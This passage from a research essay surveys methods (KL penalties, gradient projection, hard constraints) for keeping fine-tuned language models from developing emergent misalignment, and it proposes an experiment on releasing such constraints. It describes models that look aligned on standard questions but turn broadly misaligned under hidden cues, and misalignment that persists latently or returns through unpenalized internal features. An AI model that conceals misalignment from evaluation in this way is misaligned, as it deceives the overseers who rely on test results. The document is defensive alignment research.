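A weaker KL penalty could let a model learn the general solution while keeping the resulting misalignment too weak to show in its answers. When Soligo and colleagues scaled up such a model's fine-tuned weights, the misalignment appeared. With stronger penalties, scaling up the weights did not produce general misalignment.

For example, suppose the chance of a misaligned answer is 1/(1 + exp(8 − 10s)), where s is the strength of the general solution. At s = 0.3 the chance is 0.7%, and a test of 100 answers would find no misaligned ones about half the time. Tripling the weights raises s to 0.9 and the chance to 73%. The model at s = 0.3 would satisfy a limit on the rate of misaligned answers, so such a limit would leave the general solution in place, as the weak penalty does.

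*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a similar problem with three other remedies: diluting the bad data, fine-tuning on good data afterwards, and *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompts ask for the bad behavior so that the model is less likely to show it without being asked. After any of the three, a model can look fine on standard questions but still be broadly misaligned when the prompt contains certain cues, which are hard to list in advance. A 0% misalignment score on general questions is therefore weak evidence that two models behave the same way.

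### Penalties on different data

Other researchers have tried to keep fine-tuning narrow, and their results depend heavily on which examples they use to measure the change in behavior. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) computes the KL divergence on the harmful training examples themselves, so its penalty directly opposes the narrow behavior. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers after training on bad medical or legal advice.

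| KL coefficient | Medical data: general questions | Medical data: medical questions | Legal data: general questions | Legal data: legal questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8% | 51.7% | 25.3% | 22.7% |
| 0.01 | 15.4% | 53.4% | 23.5% | 22.1% |
| 0.03 | 10.3% | 52.5% | 18.4% | 19.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 35.8% | 3.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 6.6% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

When the penalty eliminated general misalignment, it also eliminated most of the narrow behavior. The same penalty stopped a model from learning harmless arithmetic in which the symbols had swapped meanings. The model scored 0%, compared with 30% after ordinary fine-tuning. Soligo and colleagues, who applied their penalty only to other domains, didn't face the trade-off between removing general misalignment and keeping the narrow behavior to the same degree. A hard limit on KL divergence over the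 training examples would also create this trade-off, since the designer wants the model to change on those examples.

Kaczér and colleagues compared the KL penalty with four other methods, none of which is a constraint. A penalty on changes in internal activations had almost no effect. Adding an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that training pushes the weights less toward producing it, cut general misalignment by 97% on average, but usually weakened the narrow behavior and ruined a separate reinforcement-learning run. Inoculation prompting helped only modestly in the 7-billion-parameter model. Kaczér and colleagues recommend mixing in good examples to which a misaligned model assigns especially low probability. Adding 5% more data this way cut general misalignment by 94% and left the narrow behavior intact. Most of these results, including those in the table, come from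 single runs.

A KL penalty can also reduce side effects of ordinary fine-tuning. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on mathematics and programming and measured how far they drifted on tests of qualities such as truthfulness, refusal of harmful requests and willingness to accept correction. The average shift was 4.68 percentage points with no penalty, 4.26 with a coefficient of 0.05, 3.80 with 0.1 and 2.29 with 0.5. A tenfold increase in the coefficient cut the drift by a little under half. Another model might need a different coefficient to keep drift within the same limit. The penalty also undid some improvements, because it pulled the models back toward their starting point whether a change was good or bad.

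Behavior can change even while a penalty stays on. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, found 20 internal features that could switch misalignment on and off, and penalized a model whenever fine-tuning pushed them toward misalignment. The penalty, which they call a constraint, is the squared violation multiplied by a fixed coefficient. After one pass through bad financial advice, general misalignment was 40% without the penalty, 21% with a coefficient of 1,000 and 2.8% with 100,000, though 12% of answers were incoherent at the highest setting. With more passes, misalignment gradually came back while the penalty was still on.

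Misalignment seems to have returned through features other than the 20 that were penalized. It returned even when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze all the later layers. They then found new features in the same layer that could also steer the model, and penalizing both sets kept misalignment lower. A hard limit on the original 20 would also have left the new features unrestricted. In a continued-training test, a poor measure of what the designer wants to restrict could therefore matter more than the choice between a penalty and a hard limit.

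### Projections and other constraints

*Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods, some of which are closer to constraints. Each method could use a small set of good examples that didn't cover every situation where misalignment might appear.

| Method | How it holds behavior in place | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed data | Trains on the good examples too, sometimes with extra weight | Loss weight |
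| KL penalty | Penalizes changed outputs on the good examples | Fixed penalty |
| "Representation constraint" | Penalizes changed activations on the good examples | Fixed penalty |
| DPO | Trains the model to rank good answers above bad ones | Extra loss |
| Gradient projection | Removes the part of each update that would affect the good examples | Constraint on each step |
| Safe LoRA | Projects the adapter's weights onto directions linked to earlier safety training | Constraint on weights |
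| O-LoRA | Pushes the adapters for the two kinds of data toward perpendicular directions | Soft restriction on weights |

In the experiment with bad medical advice, the KL penalty and DPO best combined narrow behavior with general alignment. Safe LoRA did worse than the other methods tested, and O-LoRA did so badly that the researchers left it out of their plots. In a second experiment, a model learned to find greatest common divisors from examples in which the user was always right, and began agreeing with users who were wrong. Gradient projection gave the best result there, but results varied a lot across the six seeds.

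*Gradient projection* works like this. Let t be the gradient of the loss on the new task and a the gradient of the loss on the good examples. Training uses

t − (t·a/|a|²)a

in place of t. To first order, a small step along this direction leaves the loss on the good examples unchanged. When the two goals conflict, t·a is negative, and the formula is equivalent to adding the good examples' loss with a coefficient of −t·a/|a|². The method therefore sets its own price at every step. It constrains each step and not the total drift, so small errors can accumulate.

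Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, use a similar correction but apply it only when an update would break a limit or approach it too quickly. The limit is meant to ensure that the log-probability of the safe answer drops by more than 0.1 on no more than 5% of safety examples. Gradient descent can't work with a count of violations directly, so they replace the count with max(1 + 10(Δ − 0.1), 0), where Δ is the drop on one example, and keep its average at or below 0.05. This expression simplifies to max(10Δ, 0), so the method actually limits the average drop to 0.005, counting improvements as zero.

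They tested it on three models with fine-tuning data that were half harmful, and report that it consistently outperformed existing defenses. They wanted to keep a model safe on all harmful prompts, so they had no reason to preserve bad behavior in one domain. But their correction would suit an experiment on release, because it needs no penalty coefficient and starts from the original model, which already meets the limit.

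Nadaf imposed the most drastic constraint, removing the directions in a model's activations that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one at every step of fine-tuning. General misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. However, the score for the narrow behavior also fell from 0.902 to zero, so there was no narrow solution to test by releasing the constraint. Removing the same directions from the weight updates instead had no effect on general misalignment (26.6% against 26.7%). Even a constraint that is enforced exactly can therefore be too broad or act on the wrong part of the computation.

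### Response length and learning schedules

Some of the evidence on emergent misalignment is more fragile than it first looked. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. About 40 good examples seemed to cure the misalignment, and the second round of bad advice had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the model became misaligned again in the second round. They still reproduced emergent misalignment, but the rapid and lasting cure largely disappeared.

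Answer length matters in any experiment that changes the data between phases. In Soligo and colleagues' release test, the medical data stayed the same, so a change in answer length there can't explain the reversion. Removing the penalty also removed the examples from other domains, but GPT-4o had written those to match the medical examples' structure as closely as possible. A repeat of the test should still report answer lengths.

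Another question is whether training can settle in a narrow solution without a penalty. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice under several learning schedules, which control how the step size rises and falls. They looked for pairs of runs where one had both a lower training loss and better general alignment. With 24 test questions, such pairs differed in alignment by up to 19 points on a 100-point scale. With 200 or more questions, the largest difference was between 1.5 and 4.1 points. No schedule gave meaningfully better alignment at an equal or lower loss, and runs that fit the bad advice better were usually more misaligned.

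This agrees with the finding that the general solution fits better, but it doesn't rule out a narrow one. Soligo and colleagues' narrow solutions had a higher loss than the general ones, so a search for better alignment at lower loss would have missed them. Zhang and colleagues also varied only the schedule, on one model and one dataset.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. Stopping training early avoided it in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. Elcock and colleagues are less optimistic about early stopping for the milder drift they studied, since much of it can appear by the time the model has learned its task. A release experiment should therefore use a model that reliably becomes misaligned without the penalty, and record its behavior throughout training instead of only at the end.

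### Release from a hard limit

Soligo and colleagues used only a penalty to keep the behavior narrow, so their comparison doesn't include a model trained under a hard constraint. A researcher could add one by measuring their narrow model's average KL divergence on the other domains, say 0.02, and training a second model with that value as a hard limit. Entesari and Fazlyab's correction or a Lagrangian method could enforce the limit. A stricter version could borrow from *Every Sample Counts*, which gives each training example its own limit and multiplier, so that small changes on other questions can't offset a large change on one.

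The two models should then match in medical loss, rate of bad medical advice, KL divergence and general misalignment, including when their weights are scaled up. The researcher would remove the penalty from one and the limit from the other, train both on the same medical data in the same order, and record how quickly general misalignment returns.

If the two models have exactly the same weights, there is no reason to expect different results. In the two-weight example, a limit on g² equal to its value under the penalty gives the same n and g. Removing either the penalty or the limit leaves the same push of −0.18 on g, just as removing them left both vehicles with the same reward slope. With the same data and a fresh optimizer, every later step is also the same.

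The optimizer's state could still preserve a difference between the two runs, though. Adam divides its steps by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, and with the usual setting this average keeps 99.9% of its old value at each step. One pass through 6,000 examples in batches of 16 takes 375 steps, after which the gradients from before the release still make up 69% of the average. If swings in the multiplier had doubled those gradients in the constrained run, its first steps after release would be about half as long. Resetting the optimizer in both runs would remove this effect, and running the experiment with and without the reset would measure it.

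Two models can also give identical answers with different weights. A LoRA adapter multiplies two matrices, and in the simplest case each matrix is a single number. The pairs (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) have the same product, so they affect every answer in the same way. But a small gradient step changes the product at a rate proportional to the sum of the two numbers' squares, which is 2 for the first pair and 4.25 for the second. After release, the second adapter's product would initially change more than twice as fast.

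The path to the narrow solution may also matter. A Lagrangian method that starts its multiplier at zero would let the model learn general misalignment first and suppress it afterwards. Soligo and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to a generally misaligned model eventually produces a narrowly misaligned one, but their weak-penalty result suggests that some of the general solution could survive unnoticed during this training. Such a model might revert to general misalignment faster once the penalty is removed than one trained under a strong penalty from the start. A method that kept the model within the KL limit throughout training might leave less of the general solution in place.

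Even then, the cause might be the changing weight on the KL term and not the constraint. A third arm would help tell the two apart. Its penalty weight would rise from zero at the same pace as the multiplier and stay at its final value until release.
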